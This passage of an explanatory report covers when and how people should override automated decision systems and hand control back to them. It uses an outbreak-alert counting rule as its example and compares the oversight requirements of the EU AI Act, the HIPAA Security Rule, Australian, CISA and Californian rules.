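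The agency could instead require at least 36 reports on two consecutive nights before the system resumes. With the faulty network, any two consecutive nights would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of meeting this condition. Once engineers had fully repaired the network, so that an average of three laboratories were late, the system would meet the condition in less than three nights on average. A threshold of 40 would be too strict, because one small laboratory with a slow computer could keep the system off for weeks.

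Control should return to the system only after the epidemiologist confirms it, because the situation may have changed by the time the data are good again. The speed readings on Air France 447 were correct again within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling. Similarly, if the outbreak turns out to involve a new infection, the old alert level of 100 may no longer make sense, even with all 40 laboratories reporting.

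The person who made the override could return authority in stages. The system might resume alerts a few days before it is allowed to send an all-clear, since a false all-clear during an outbreak is likely to do more harm than an unnecessary alert. The log should record who approved each stage and on what evidence. Staff should also read out any open override at each shift change so that it isn't left open by accident, as happened in 2003 when nobody switched the estimator schedule back on.

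### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act applies its human oversight rule, Article 14, to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. They also include AI that classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances, or sorts emergency patients by urgency. The outbreak agency's counting rule would probably fall outside the Act, because people wrote the whole rule and it involves no learning or inference.

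These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that overseers can override and stop them, understand their limits, notice anomalies and stay aware of automation bias. The Act requires prior approval only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

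The HIPAA Security Rule in the United States covers emergency access to records, not automated decisions. The two sets of rules compare as follows:

| Step | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | HIPAA Security Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Overseers need competence, training, authority and support | Users need access rights and a unique identity |
| Reason for each override | Not specified | Not specified |
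| Expiry | Not specified | Automatic logoff after inactivity, or a documented reason for not using it |
| Log | Automatic records, kept for at least six months | A way to record activity in the system |
| Review | The organisation must monitor the system in use | Regular review of activity records, at no fixed interval |
| Return of control | Not specified | A procedure for restoring lost data, but none for resuming automated decisions |
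| Staff for simultaneous requests | No minimum | No minimum |

Australia's rule on My Health Record is more precise because it specifies the kind of threat that justifies an override. But most of the clinics and pharmacies surveyed did not know they had used the override function, so even a precise rule depends on local review.

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The guidance recommends human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms so that an AI failure does not disrupt critical operations. It also advises against relying on language models for safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary, unlike the grid standard TOP-010-1, which sets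 binding rules on data quality and alarms.

None of these rules sets a threshold for handing decisions to people, a maximum time for the handover, or a test for returning control. Some of this flexibility is reasonable because a power grid and a hospital ward need very different limits. The lack of staffing requirements for simultaneous requests is more serious. A company could give every overseer the right training and authority, keep perfect logs, and still have 600 cars waiting for an answer. A regulator might argue that such oversight is not effective, as Article 14 requires, but the company would have no required staffing level to plan for.

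California sets a 30-second limit for connecting first responders with a robotaxi company, but the limit covers only calls from people and does not apply to requests from cars. A similar rule for those requests could require each company to show in a drill how long its staff take to answer when, for example, a tenth of its fleet requests help within five minutes.
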